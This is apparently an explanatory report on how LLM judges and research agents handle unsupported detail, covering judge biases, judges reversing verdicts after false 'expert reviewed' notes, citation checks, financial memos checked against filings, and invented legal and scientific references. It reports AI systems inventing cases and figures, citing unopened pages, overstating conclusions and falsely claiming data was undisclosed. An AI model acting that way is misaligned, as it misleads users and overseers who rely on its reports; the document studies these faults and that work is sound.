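Because automatic judges can themselves hallucinate, Choi and colleagues measured factuality separately, with a program that split each idea into small claims and compared them with Wikipedia passages. But factuality and market relevance together made up only 10% of the reward, while PBIG's criteria made up 80%, and the final test left out factuality.

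In that test, a different judge gave MBA-k 3.99 out of 4 for specificity. GPT-5 mini and three Gemini models scored 4.00 without any such training, so this criterion hardly distinguishes between good models any more. The market-size score changed much more, from 1.99 out of 3 for an earlier version trained only to imitate sample ideas to 2.75 for MBA-k. The next best model scored 2.35. The judge's scores would be the same whether MBA-k learned to find products that more people need or to describe its products as if more people needed them.

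Human raters could help separate these explanations, but Choi and colleagues leave that to future work. They suggest that experts might like the ideas, since human raters had ranked MK2's system highly on the same criteria in the two computing fields. But there is reason to doubt this, because MK2's materials chemistry ideas did well with LLM judges but not with human experts.

### Concreteness bias

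In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) used the term "concreteness bias" for a judge's tendency to find an answer more credible because it contains specific details such as figures, technical terms and citations. They ran several judges, including versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, on existing tests and looked for patterns in the errors. They then tried each suspected pattern on further examples and kept those that misled most of the judges.

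Another pattern they found, "empty reference bias", is also relevant to pitches. If a user asks for a summary but forgets to attach the text, a good answer points this out, while a weak model may invent a summary. Judges tended to prefer the invented summary. A judge with the same bias would probably prefer an invented misrouting rate to a statement that nobody had measured the rate.

Park and colleagues had only 80 test cases for six biases, too few to measure any one of them well. Zhou, Huang and colleagues built a larger test, JudgeBiasBench, in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (2026). For each bias, they took 500 pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared. To test concreteness, they had one Gemini model rewrite both answers, removing detail from the one people preferred and adding detail to the other, while changing as little else as possible. They kept the 362 rewritten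 pairs in which a stronger Gemini model still agreed with the human preference.

They treated citations as a separate bias, so concreteness here means mainly figures and technical terms. In their illustration, the better answer states that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, and the worse one that "0.110 is 0.20 greater than 0.90". They measured how often such rewriting changed a judge's mind for the worse:

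flip rate = correct verdicts that became wrong after rewriting ÷ all verdicts that were correct before it

Starting from correct verdicts keeps the effect of the added detail apart from mistakes the judge would have made anyway.

| Judge | Type | Correct before rewriting | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | General | 79.0% | 1.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General | 79.3% | 1.7% |
| o4-mini | General | 84.0% | 5.6% |
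| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Reward model | 81.2% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General | 82.9% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | General, small | 68.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | General, older | 66.3% | 45.5% |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | Tuned for judging | 60.8% | 68.6% |
| Auto-J-13B | Tuned for judging | 64.4% | 75.1% |

These percentages imply that Auto-J judged about 233 pairs correctly before the rewriting and got about 175 of them wrong afterwards. Kimi-K2 got about 4 of its 286 correct pairs wrong after the rewriting, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 5 of its 287, a difference of one verdict.

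Zhou and colleagues suggest that general models resist misleading detail because they are larger and know more, and that tuning a model to judge may teach it to rely on superficial cues. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B, a general model about as large as Prometheus, had a flip rate of 15.9%. Special training can also help. The Skywork reward model, which is built on Qwen3-8B, did better than Qwen3-8B, and Zhou and colleagues credit the larger and cleaner set of human preferences in its training. A company that buys a specialised judge would therefore have to test it to find out whether the tuning helped or hurt.

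Adding detail made MK2's judge, Qwen3-8B, get one in eight of its previously correct verdicts wrong. Other irrelevant features affected it much more. It got 41.2% wrong when the worse answer was longer and 45.8% wrong when the order of the two answers was swapped. PBIG's character limits left little room for differences in length, but a preference for figures still may not have been the most serious problem in MK2's contest.

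The strongest models' low flip rates probably make them look better than they are. A pair stayed in the test only if a strong Gemini model judged it correctly after the rewriting, which removed many of the pairs that would have fooled a model of that quality. Some of the 138 discarded pairs were no doubt rightly removed, because the rewriting had made the worse answer better, but the published counts don't separate these from the pairs that fooled Gemini.

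A more basic limit is that a judge cannot determine by reasoning alone whether large companies misroute 40% of their tickets. A capable judge can often work out the right answer to a chatbot question, for example by using arithmetic to see that 0.110 is not greater than 0.90. JudgeBiasBench has no separate category for claims that cannot be checked by reasoning alone.

Newer judges have lost some of the old biases. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased*, compared two judges from 2024 with five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Swapping the order of the answers changed 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for the two older judges and at most 6 for any of the newer ones, after subtracting the changes that occurred when a judge simply saw the same prompt again. The newer judges also penalized padding, which GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded.

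Newer judges reacted to invented citations no less strongly than older ones, but they penalised answers that included them. When Lukassen and colleagues attached a fake reference to the better answer, the newer judges often switched to the other one. This may be sensible, since some of the references were implausible. The study included no real references for comparison, and it didn't test unsourced figures. If judges distrust a doubtful source more than a missing one, they would favour a pitch that gives "40%" with no source over one that gives it with a bad source.

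### Faults that cost no points

To penalise an unsupported claim, a judge has to detect that the support is missing. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this using the work of research agents, AI systems that search for information over many steps and write a report. They took records of these searches and finished reports, and used a language model to introduce one specific fault into a copy of each, such as an omitted piece of evidence or a misused search result. Two people then checked that the fault was present in the copy and absent from the original.

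In the main test, 14 judges scored the original and the damaged copy separately. A judge succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score.

| What was damaged | Best judge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning during the search | GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% |
| Use of search and other tools | GPT-5.3-Codex | 54.5% |
| The final report | GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% |

These rates count a tie as a failure, so a judge that gave every report 8 out of 10 would have a success rate of zero. A rate of 50% or lower therefore doesn't show that the judge did no better than a coin toss. The published rates don't separate ties from cases where the judge preferred the damaged copy, and many of the failures may be ties, where the fault made no difference to the score. Ties are still a problem for anyone who selects reports by score. When the fault was in the search itself, the judge had the record of what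 the agent had found, so a lack of evidence doesn't explain those failures.

Judges did better when they looked at one passage or step at a time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on reports rose from 32.5% to 56.9%, and GPT-5.4's on reasoning rose from 37.1% to 55.7%. This would help less with a 150-word pitch, where a claim is harder to overlook. Success rates fell when a judge had to pick the original from a group with four to seven damaged versions, as in best-of-N selection, because each extra version is another chance to miss a fault. These judges are no longer the best available, and newer ones may catch more faults.

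### Confident scores for business ideas

Hirota and colleagues tested four LLM judges on PBIG-DATA, the collection of expert scores for ideas from the contest. All four were versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, the largest with 235 billion parameters. When the judges had only the rubric, their agreement with experts was close to chance on many of the criteria. This is weak evidence about the judges' quality, because the experts barely agreed with one another and no judge could match them all.

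Each judge gave a confidence rating from 0 to 100 with its score, and Hirota and colleagues planned to discard any prediction rated below 80. At most 0.32% of predictions for any criterion in any field fell below that threshold. Experts often gave the same idea different scores, so a well-calibrated judge would have given much lower confidence ratings when predicting any one expert's score. But the prompt didn't define confidence, and the ratings may instead reflect how well a score fitted the rubric. Either way, a company could not use these ratings to decide which ideas need a human check, because nearly all the ratings are high.

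One example suggests that a judge can learn an expert's standards from that expert's earlier scores. The business idea was to customise the screens of electronic medical records software using a patented method. An expert gave it 2 out of 5 for innovativeness. A judge shown this expert's other scores also gave it a 2 and called it "a known use case in healthcare IT". A judge shown a mixture of other experts' scores gave it a 4 and called it a "plausible but not obvious" extension of the patent.

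The two judges described the idea in similar terms and differed mainly in how strict they were. Neither had a search tool, so anything they knew about existing healthcare software had to come from their parameters or the prompt. A judge's reasons can therefore also contain unsupported claims, and a manager who reads "a known use case" beside a score may assume that the judge searched the market.

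Research proposals are similar, since their value depends on work nobody has done yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals for which researchers reported strong confidence and a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale.

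The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%. With so few pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were then among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

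TASTE measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which proposals would work. It also doesn't identify what misled the models. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals answered the same question, models paid too much attention to how well each one answered it. This differs from concreteness bias, but in both cases the judge relies on visible features of the text to assess a value that depends on something the text doesn't show.

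### Judges that gather their own evidence

One remedy is to let the judge look things up. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026), which tests how well models judge scientific papers, found that structured tools helped more than any other single aid. They raised the scores of four models, including Claude Fable 5, from roughly 20–33 to 47–52 on one of its two scales, though even the highest score earned only a D. Claude Opus 4.8 gained less, reaching 34.5.

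A judge with tools may also disregard what it finds. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judges the full record of another AI agent's work, along with tools to inspect the result. For example, a judge could query a database to check whether the agent had moved all the data correctly. Each judge assessed the work with and without a false note that a domain expert had reviewed it. The note always contradicted the judge's original verdict.

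The note led judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived, then gave the work a failing verdict anyway. In 67% to 75% of their reversals, the two Claude judges likewise investigated properly, stated the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. The other two judges more often stopped investigating too early or invented a reason to agree with the note.

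A note that asserted a claim had much more effect than one that asked the judge to check the claim, and "definitely" had more effect than "might". This is a concern for business pitches, which are full of flat assertions. But the experiment tested comments about the work, and when Brown and colleagues placed a comment inside the record under review, it had only about half as much effect. A pitch's own claims may therefore influence a judge less than a covering note saying that analysts have already approved the pitch. False notes of success also did less damage than false notes of failure on four of the five sets of tasks.

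The experiment compared judges with and without the note, and all of them had tools. It therefore shows that tools don't protect a judge from a confident false statement, but not whether they make a judge more accurate overall. Its tasks also had answers that a program could verify. Reversals were rarer for software repairs with tests that the judge could run than for tasks that were harder to check. A judge researching VerticalIQ would have no test to run.

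Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on one of the Claude judges. The most effective was an added instruction to decide from the evidence and not defer to earlier reviews. With this instruction, the note overturned 5% of the judge's correct verdicts, down from 18%. But when the judge's original verdict was wrong, the note pointed towards the right answer, and with the instruction the judge corrected only 12% of those mistakes, down from 30%.

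## Grounding: financial memos and market reports checked against sources

A judge with a search tool can look for the source of a figure, and so can a manager with an afternoon to spare. Finding one doesn't settle the matter, because a claim is well grounded only if all of the following hold:

1. The source exists.
2. The source contains the claim.
3. Whoever produced the source was in a position to know.
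4. The figure applies to the case at hand.

The 14.3% reassignment rate for cloud incidents meets the first three conditions but not the last, because the pitch for VerticalIQ is about helpdesk tickets. Even a claim that meets all four may be false. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, no current benchmark covers the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the source passage and the source's reliability. Each of the available studies covers part of it.

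### A market report with eleven references

The appendix to *Time to REFLECT* discusses an AI research agent's report on video-editing software. The report gives Adobe Premiere Pro about 35% of the market, Final Cut Pro about 25% and DaVinci Resolve about 15%. Its five references come after all three figures, so a reader can't tell which page is meant to support which share. Two are general market overviews from research firms, and the other three are software reviews and comparisons, including one from PCMag.

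*Time to REFLECT* criticises the gap between such exact-looking shares and their indirect sources, but doesn't report whether any of the five pages contains the 35%. Even if PCMag's page did, its reviewers test software and have no obvious way to count every company's customers, so at best they would be repeating someone else's estimate. A research firm might have surveyed buyers or collected sales figures, but readers would need to see its method to know.

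In January 2026, a commentary in the trade publication How2Power advised buyers of market reports to look for a documented method and for analysts with a record in the industry. It warned against anyone who claims equal competence in unrelated fields, such as AI processors and bowling pins. It also listed overly precise growth rates and perfectly round forecasts as warning signs. Those two signs cast doubt on so many numbers that the method and the analyst's record are probably better tests.

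The video-editing report also doesn't say what its market shares measure, such as revenue or users. Suppose ten million people pay $200 a year for one program and another ten million use a rival for free. The first program has all the revenue but half the users. This difference matters because the report partly attributes DaVinci Resolve's growth to its free version. The three shares leave only 25% for every other product, including CapCut, which the user had asked about.

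Other figures in the report conflict with one another. It values the whole market at $2.5 billion to $3.65 billion in 2025 and at no more than $5 billion in 2029. It also forecasts that AI video-editing tools will grow from $1.6 billion in 2025 to $9.3 billion in 2030, or about 42% a year. At that rate, AI tools alone would reach about $6.5 billion in 2029, more than the highest forecast for the whole market. The sources probably define the market differently. Each number may match its own source, and checking the claims one at a time would then miss the conflict.

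### Do citations support the claims?

Language models sometimes cite web pages that don't exist. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links cited by ten models and research agents. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links failed. Between 3% and 13% of all links failed and also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. Those pages probably never existed, though the archive is incomplete. This fault is easy to fix with a tool that tests links. When three models could use one, fewer than 1% of the links in their final answers were confirmed as broken.

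A working link is weak evidence that the cited page supports the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write reports with citations and used another model to compare each claim with the page cited for it. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and 81% to 96% of pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

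The remaining claims were not all false, because the check failed a claim if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it, or left it uncertain. The check also treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, though the citation may not have applied to all of them.

Models' claims were less likely to be supported by their sources when the models could search more. As Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. At least 92% of links still worked and led to relevant pages at every limit, so a reader who only clicked on the links would have missed the decline. The researchers suggest that models confuse facts from different pages when they have too many to combine.

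Language models seem to be particularly weak with numbers. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) examined four research agents' reports on listed companies.

| Agent | Numerical claims supported by their citations | Descriptive claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 84.9% | 89.4% |
| Perplexity | 73.7% | 88.7% |
| Gemini | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Grok | 50.2% | 61.9% |

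Numerical claims did worse for all four. This may be because a descriptive claim can be right in more ways than a number, which has to match the source. In one report, the agent wrote that the UK competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024. The government page it cited was about that investigation but gave the date as 3 November.

Sources can also support a claim only partly. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 real citations in answers to biomedical questions. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37% of cases, partly supported it in 47% and did not support it in 16%. Partial support may be of little use for a business figure. If a survey found that 40% of employees had at some time had a ticket sent to the wrong team, it would contain VerticalIQ's number but would not show that 40% of tickets are sent to the wrong team. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark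 for research reports, guards against this by instructing its automatic checker to preserve dates, scale, denominators and conditions.

A report's conclusions can also be too strong even when each has some support. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this "smoothing" in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They used one program to find evidence for each conclusion in the documents the report cited, and another to find evidence there that limited or contradicted it. A model then scored the mismatch between the conclusion and the evidence from 1 to 5. On every set of questions, at least 22% of every system's conclusions scored 3 or more, which the researchers regard as materially misleading. For Gemini Deep Research, the share was 85% to 93%. These shares are uncertain because, in a sample, a human annotator gave 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that the model had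 scored that high.

One likely cause is that agents cite pages they haven't opened. Across 65 reports, GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, which can easily include a percentage without its definition. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full documents and instructions to match their claims to the evidence. The share of conclusions scoring 3 or more fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Neither the documents nor the instructions alone lowered the share nearly as much.

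References can also get lost inside a system. Many research agents divide the work between a searcher, a researcher who writes notes and an orchestrator that assembles the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three such systems. Components that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sampled sentences, compared with 62% for one that summarised all the results of a search together. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 85% of the errors in final reports arose in the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes such as missing references. A claim with a missing reference may be correct, but the reader can't check it against its source.

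Revising a report can make its sourcing worse. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found that when Perplexity's Sonar agent reflected on its own draft and revised it, 68% of the resulting reports had no citations left. Anyone who checks references therefore needs to check the final version.

A model that gets its numbers from a database avoids some of these problems. *MARGEN* (Koshkin, Dai et al., 2025) describes a system that writes market reports by querying Amazon's order records. Those records should be reliable on what Amazon sold, and someone with access could rerun the queries. But a product's share of Amazon orders may differ from its share of the whole market. The system's automatic reviewer also scores only clarity and layout, so a polished report could pass with a number copied incorrectly from a query.

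### Investment memos written from filings

Company filings are about the best material a model could have for a financial report, because a listed company is the main authority on its own revenue and its filings specify the period and the accounting basis. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the relevant filings and then checked the agents' memos against those filings.

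The study covered 30 companies in ten sectors, including Apple, Boeing and Walmart, over 12 quarters from 2023 to 2025. The source documents for each company and quarter were a quarterly or annual report, the earnings release and sometimes a presentation or call transcript. The four agents were Codex (running GPT-5.5), Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6), DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-flash. Each wrote 360 memos of 900 to 1,200 words plus a table of key figures, for a total of 1,440 memos. The prompt banned outside knowledge, unsupported figures and price targets. If a figure was missing from the documents, the agent had to state that the company had not disclosed it.

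A program split the memos into 77,272 claims. Another program searched the filings for evidence on each claim and compared the claim with the evidence only if they matched in company, period, measure, units and accounting basis. It then gave the claim one of five labels.

| Label | Meaning | Share of all claims | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | Matching evidence supports the claim | 43.8% | 37.3–47.4% |
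| Partially verified | Evidence supports the main point but not every detail | 35.0% | 26.6–42.5% |
| Not applicable | An opinion or disclaimer, with no fact to check | 12.4% | 8.4–19.1% |
| Unverified | A factual claim that the evidence doesn't settle | 7.4% | 5.2–10.6% |
| Refuted | Matching evidence contradicts a material part of the claim | 1.4% | 1.17–1.77% |

Nearly three quarters of the refuted claims contained a wrong value. Most of the others contained a wrong growth calculation or stated that the company had not disclosed a figure when it had. An investment practitioner who read some of the memos closely also found that agents had sometimes swapped adjacent table rows or confused operating cash flow with free cash flow.

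Fewer than 2% of claims were refuted, but investors read whole memos. Between 36.94% and 41.11% of memos, depending on the agent, contained at least one refuted claim, with nothing in the text to identify it.

### Why the errors cluster

The chance that a text contains an error rises with the number of claims, for the same reason that VerticalIQ's six figures are unlikely all to be right. If each of n claims has the same probability p of being refuted, whether or not the others are, then:

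P(at least one refuted claim) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Claude's memos averaged 49.8 claims, and the probability p that a claim was refuted was 1.28%. If errors are independent, the chance that a memo contains no refuted claims is 0.9872^49.8, or about 53%, so the formula predicts that about 47% of the memos will contain at least one. Luo and colleagues give the formula but don't use it to predict their results, because errors may not be independent. Comparing the formula's predictions with the results shows how far from independent the errors are.

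| Agent | Claims per memo (n) | Refuted (p) | Memos with a refuted claim, predicted | Observed | Refuted claims per affected memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 63.2 | 1.77% | 68% | 36.9% | 3.02 |
| Claude | 49.8 | 1.28% | 47% | 40.6% | 1.57 |
| Qwen | 53.3 | 1.19% | 47% | 41.1% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek | 48.4 | 1.17% | 43% | 40.3% | 1.41 |

The observed rates are lower because errors cluster in fewer memos. The effect is small for three of the agents and very large for Codex. Differences in memo length can't explain the Codex result, because the formula predicts 55% even for its shortest memo, which had 45 claims. Twenty-five Codex memos (7%) had six or more refuted claims each, and together they contain at least 150 of its 402 refuted claims.

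One reason for clustering is that a memo can repeat the same mistake. Codex's memo on Home Depot for the last quarter of fiscal 2024 has 47 claims, seven of them refuted. It states in three sections that the company did not disclose comparable sales growth, which excludes newly opened or acquired stores, but the earnings release gives it as 0.8%. Codex made 132 false statements of this kind across its memos, which probably explain much of its clustering. Qwen made two, and the other agents made none.

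The omission matters because the memo reports that total sales rose by 14.1%. An investor who also knew the 0.8% figure would have a much less favourable view of the existing stores' performance. "Not disclosed" is a factual claim and can be as misleading as a wrong number, even though it sounds cautious.

False claims cluster, with an average of three in each Codex memo that has any, so someone who finds one has good reason to check the rest of the memo. Codex had the lowest share of affected memos but the most refuted claims, so that share is a poor guide to quality on its own.

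### How far to trust the labels

A claim is "unverified" if the program couldn't settle it from the documents, perhaps because it failed to find the right passage. Unverified claims may be true, but some may be serious errors. The practitioner found memos that presented events from after the reporting period as established facts, and the filings for that period are unlikely to contradict those claims.

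The "refuted" label seems fairly reliable, since human reviewers upheld 188 of the 200 they examined (94%). If the rest are equally accurate and the mistakes are spread evenly, correcting them would lower the share of affected memos by at most about 2.5 percentage points. There is less evidence that the "verified" label, the largest category, is reliable. The paper describes an audit of these labels but has unfilled placeholders in place of the results.

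The program also missed some errors in the Home Depot memo. Under the heading for the latest quarter, the memo lists sales of $52.8 billion for building materials, $51.8 billion for decor and $48.6 billion for hardlines. These add up to $153.2 billion, but the company's total sales for the quarter were $39.7 billion. The three figures almost certainly cover the full year, yet the program labelled them "partially verified". It gave the same label to a claim that none of the listed measures had declined, even though the memo lists a 0.3% fall in decor sales just before it. One memo can't show how common such misses are, but the true share of false claims could well be higher than the refuted rate.

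### Why a pitch without sources is harder

These rates don't apply to VerticalIQ, because Claude was given the filings and told not to add unsupported figures, while GPT-4.1 was given a patent and a prompt that asked for numbers. With Claude's refuted rate of 1.28%, the formula would give only an 11% chance that at least one of the pitch's nine factual claims and forecasts is wrong.

The memos and the pitch also make different kinds of claims. Listed companies have to report their revenue, but nobody has to publish how many helpdesk tickets go to the wrong team. The pitch also depends on a forecast that misrouting will fall by 70%, whereas the memos could not include price targets.

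The refuted rate would be misleading for a pitch, because a claim counts as refuted only if a document contradicts it. With only the patent to check against, the program could not refute the 40% figure, even if the pitch had said 4% or 90% instead. A pitch full of invented figures could therefore have a refuted rate of zero. The unverified rate would be more informative. It was 7.4% for the memos, but all five of VerticalIQ's claims about the world would be unverified.

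## Confident detail in law, medicine and consulting

Legal claims are much easier to check than those in a business pitch. Nearly every point in a brief cites a source that a reader can look up, and the other side has good reason to check. Even so, courts have dealt with more than 2,000 cases of AI-invented material, mostly citations. Readers have also found invented references in scientific papers and in a report that the Australian government bought from Deloitte.

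These incidents prove that professionals sometimes pass on invented detail, but not how often, because nobody counts the documents that contain none. Measuring the rate requires either a controlled test, in which researchers set the questions and grade every answer, or an audit of a whole collection of documents.

### Invented cases in court

The best-known case in Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. Two New York lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented, with quotations. When the court and the airline's lawyers challenged the citations, the two lawyers submitted copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained more invented citations. In June 2023, the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

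The same model generated the copies, so they did not verify the cases, though they may have looked like verification. A search of a legal database would have shown within minutes that the cases did not exist.

Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*), up from 206 in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800, about a third, involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

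Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. The count therefore depends on much more than how often models invent things:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with invented material × share of those that someone notices × share of those that reach the database

A lawyer deciding whether to trust a model would most like to know what share of filings contain invented material, but the database only counts cases. Its coverage also varies by country. Vaquill, a legal AI company, reports that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed on 10 October 2026 were American. Charlotin attributes his strong US coverage to easier access to court information. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) describes a British tracker that reached 100 cases that month, but this total combines suspected and confirmed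 cases.

Charlotin's quarterly count of recorded cases involving fake citations fell during 2026 from 462 to 435 to 376, a 19% drop from the first quarter to the third. He mainly credits better models and tools. If AI-assisted filings grew by 20% over the same period (an invented figure), recorded cases per AI-assisted filing fell by 32%. But the count would also fall if judges grew tired of writing about fake citations.

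The latest figures are probably incomplete too. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November but had only 117 from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were decisions from earlier quarters. The third-quarter figure may still rise, but it would need another 86 cases to match the first quarter, so at least part of the decline is probably real.

In July 2025, Charlotin suspected that there were "many, many, many more" cases than he had found. He later told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". Both can be true, because a large number of cases can still be a small share of all court filings.

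### How often legal research tools went wrong

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test of AI research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which both companies had advertised as avoiding hallucinations. The tools search legal documents before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

The researchers registered more than 200 legal questions in advance, put them to the tools and to GPT-4, and reviewed the answers by hand. They classed an answer as hallucinated if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement, and as incomplete if it didn't address the question or lacked proper citations.

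| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | about 17% | about 18% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | about 33% | about 25% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | about 17% | over 60% |

The tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 on the same questions. But a tool that often fails to give a complete answer isn't necessarily reliable when it does give one. Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI hallucinated about equally often, but more than 40% of Ask Practical Law AI's complete answers were hallucinated, compared with about 21% of Lexis+ AI's.

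Lawyers usually need more than one answer, so the risk of error accumulates, as it does in the investment memos. If errors are independent, a tool that hallucinates in 17% of its answers has a 61% chance of at least one hallucination in five answers. At 33%, the chance is 86%. The risk may be lower in everyday research, because Magesh and colleagues designed the questions to identify the tools' weaknesses. They compared the tools with GPT-4 but not with lawyers, so the results don't show whether a lawyer without AI would have made fewer mistakes.

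Some hallucinated answers contained errors other than invented citations. In a preliminary trial, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Ask Practical Law AI accepted a user's false premise about Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's position on same-sex marriage and added more false information. Westlaw's tool described a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist.

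LexisNexis had promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Even if every link led to a real decision, that promise could mislead a customer, because *Casey*, for example, is a real decision that is no longer good law. Magesh and colleagues' definition of hallucination covers the answer as well as the link.

The tests took place in 2024, and the tools have had more than two years to improve. But the study appeared in a law journal in 2025, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* attributes the 17% to 33% range to "a 2025 article" while describing what such systems do now. The article does support the range, but for older versions of the tools.

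More recent evidence comes from Harvey, a legal AI company that tested briefs written by models. According to Hicks, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Hicks does not say how common these errors were.

These errors are harder to find than an invented case. The Free Law Project, the nonprofit that published Hicks's article, offers a free tool that looks up a citation to see whether the case exists. But someone has to read the case to see whether it supports the argument, and use a citator, a service that tracks later decisions, to see whether it is still valid. Only a lawyer who knows the client can judge whether a concession was a mistake. If better models mainly eliminate invented cases, the errors that remain will be the harder ones to find.

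### References in science and medicine

Researchers can audit scientific papers on a much larger scale because databases list most of the works that papers cite. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. A program searched for each title in two large databases of publications. It then removed non-academic sources from the unmatched titles, corrected titles that had been badly extracted, and searched Google Scholar for those that remained.

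Some titles had been impossible to find even before language models were widely available, because people make mistakes and databases have gaps. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the earlier rate of missing titles as a baseline and attributed the increase since then to language models. In simplified form:

hallucinated share = share of titles missing now − share missing before widespread use of language models

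The baseline includes real works that the databases didn't list, so it doesn't measure human error alone. Subtracting it still avoids blaming models for mistakes that people were already making.

| Archive | Main content | Estimated share of hallucinated references, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% |
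| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and humanities | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central | Published biomedical papers | 0.27% |

These rates are far below the 19.9% to 91.4% that Zhao and colleagues cite from experiments in which models generated references. No authors filtered the results of those experiments, and published papers also contain references that their authors found themselves.

The invented references are easy to miss because they are spread across many papers, with a few in each. If one of a paper's 50 references is invented, a reviewer who checks five at random has a 10% chance of finding it. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references in arXiv submissions got past its moderators, who don't systematically check references. The team also compared bioRxiv preprints with their published journal versions, where 85.3% of the hallucinated references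 remained.

Knowing how language models work doesn't seem to prevent the problem. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three leading language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference.

Invented references can also look more credible than they would with arbitrarily chosen names. Zhao and colleagues found that when invented references named real researchers, those researchers had 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references. A reader who recognises a prominent name may be less inclined to look up the paper.

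Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four archives received 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, assuming that the trends up to August continued until December. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), a review of detection tools, repeats the estimate as "around 146,932". A four-month extrapolation can't be accurate to the last digit, so "about 150,000" would more fairly describe what the researchers know.

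For medicine, the same review describes a 2026 *Lancet* study by Topaz and colleagues, which found 4,046 fabricated citations among 125.6 million references in biomedical papers, or about one in 31,000. Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central is about one in 370. They estimate 8,140 fabricated citations for August 2025 alone, about twice the *Lancet* total.

Timing explains part of the gap, because fabricated citations became more common during the period the *Lancet* study covered. The rest probably comes from differences in method. A count of identified fabrications misses any that the researchers couldn't confirm, while an increase in missing titles could have other causes, such as changes in what databases list. The true rate in biomedical papers is therefore very uncertain, though both studies found that it was rising.

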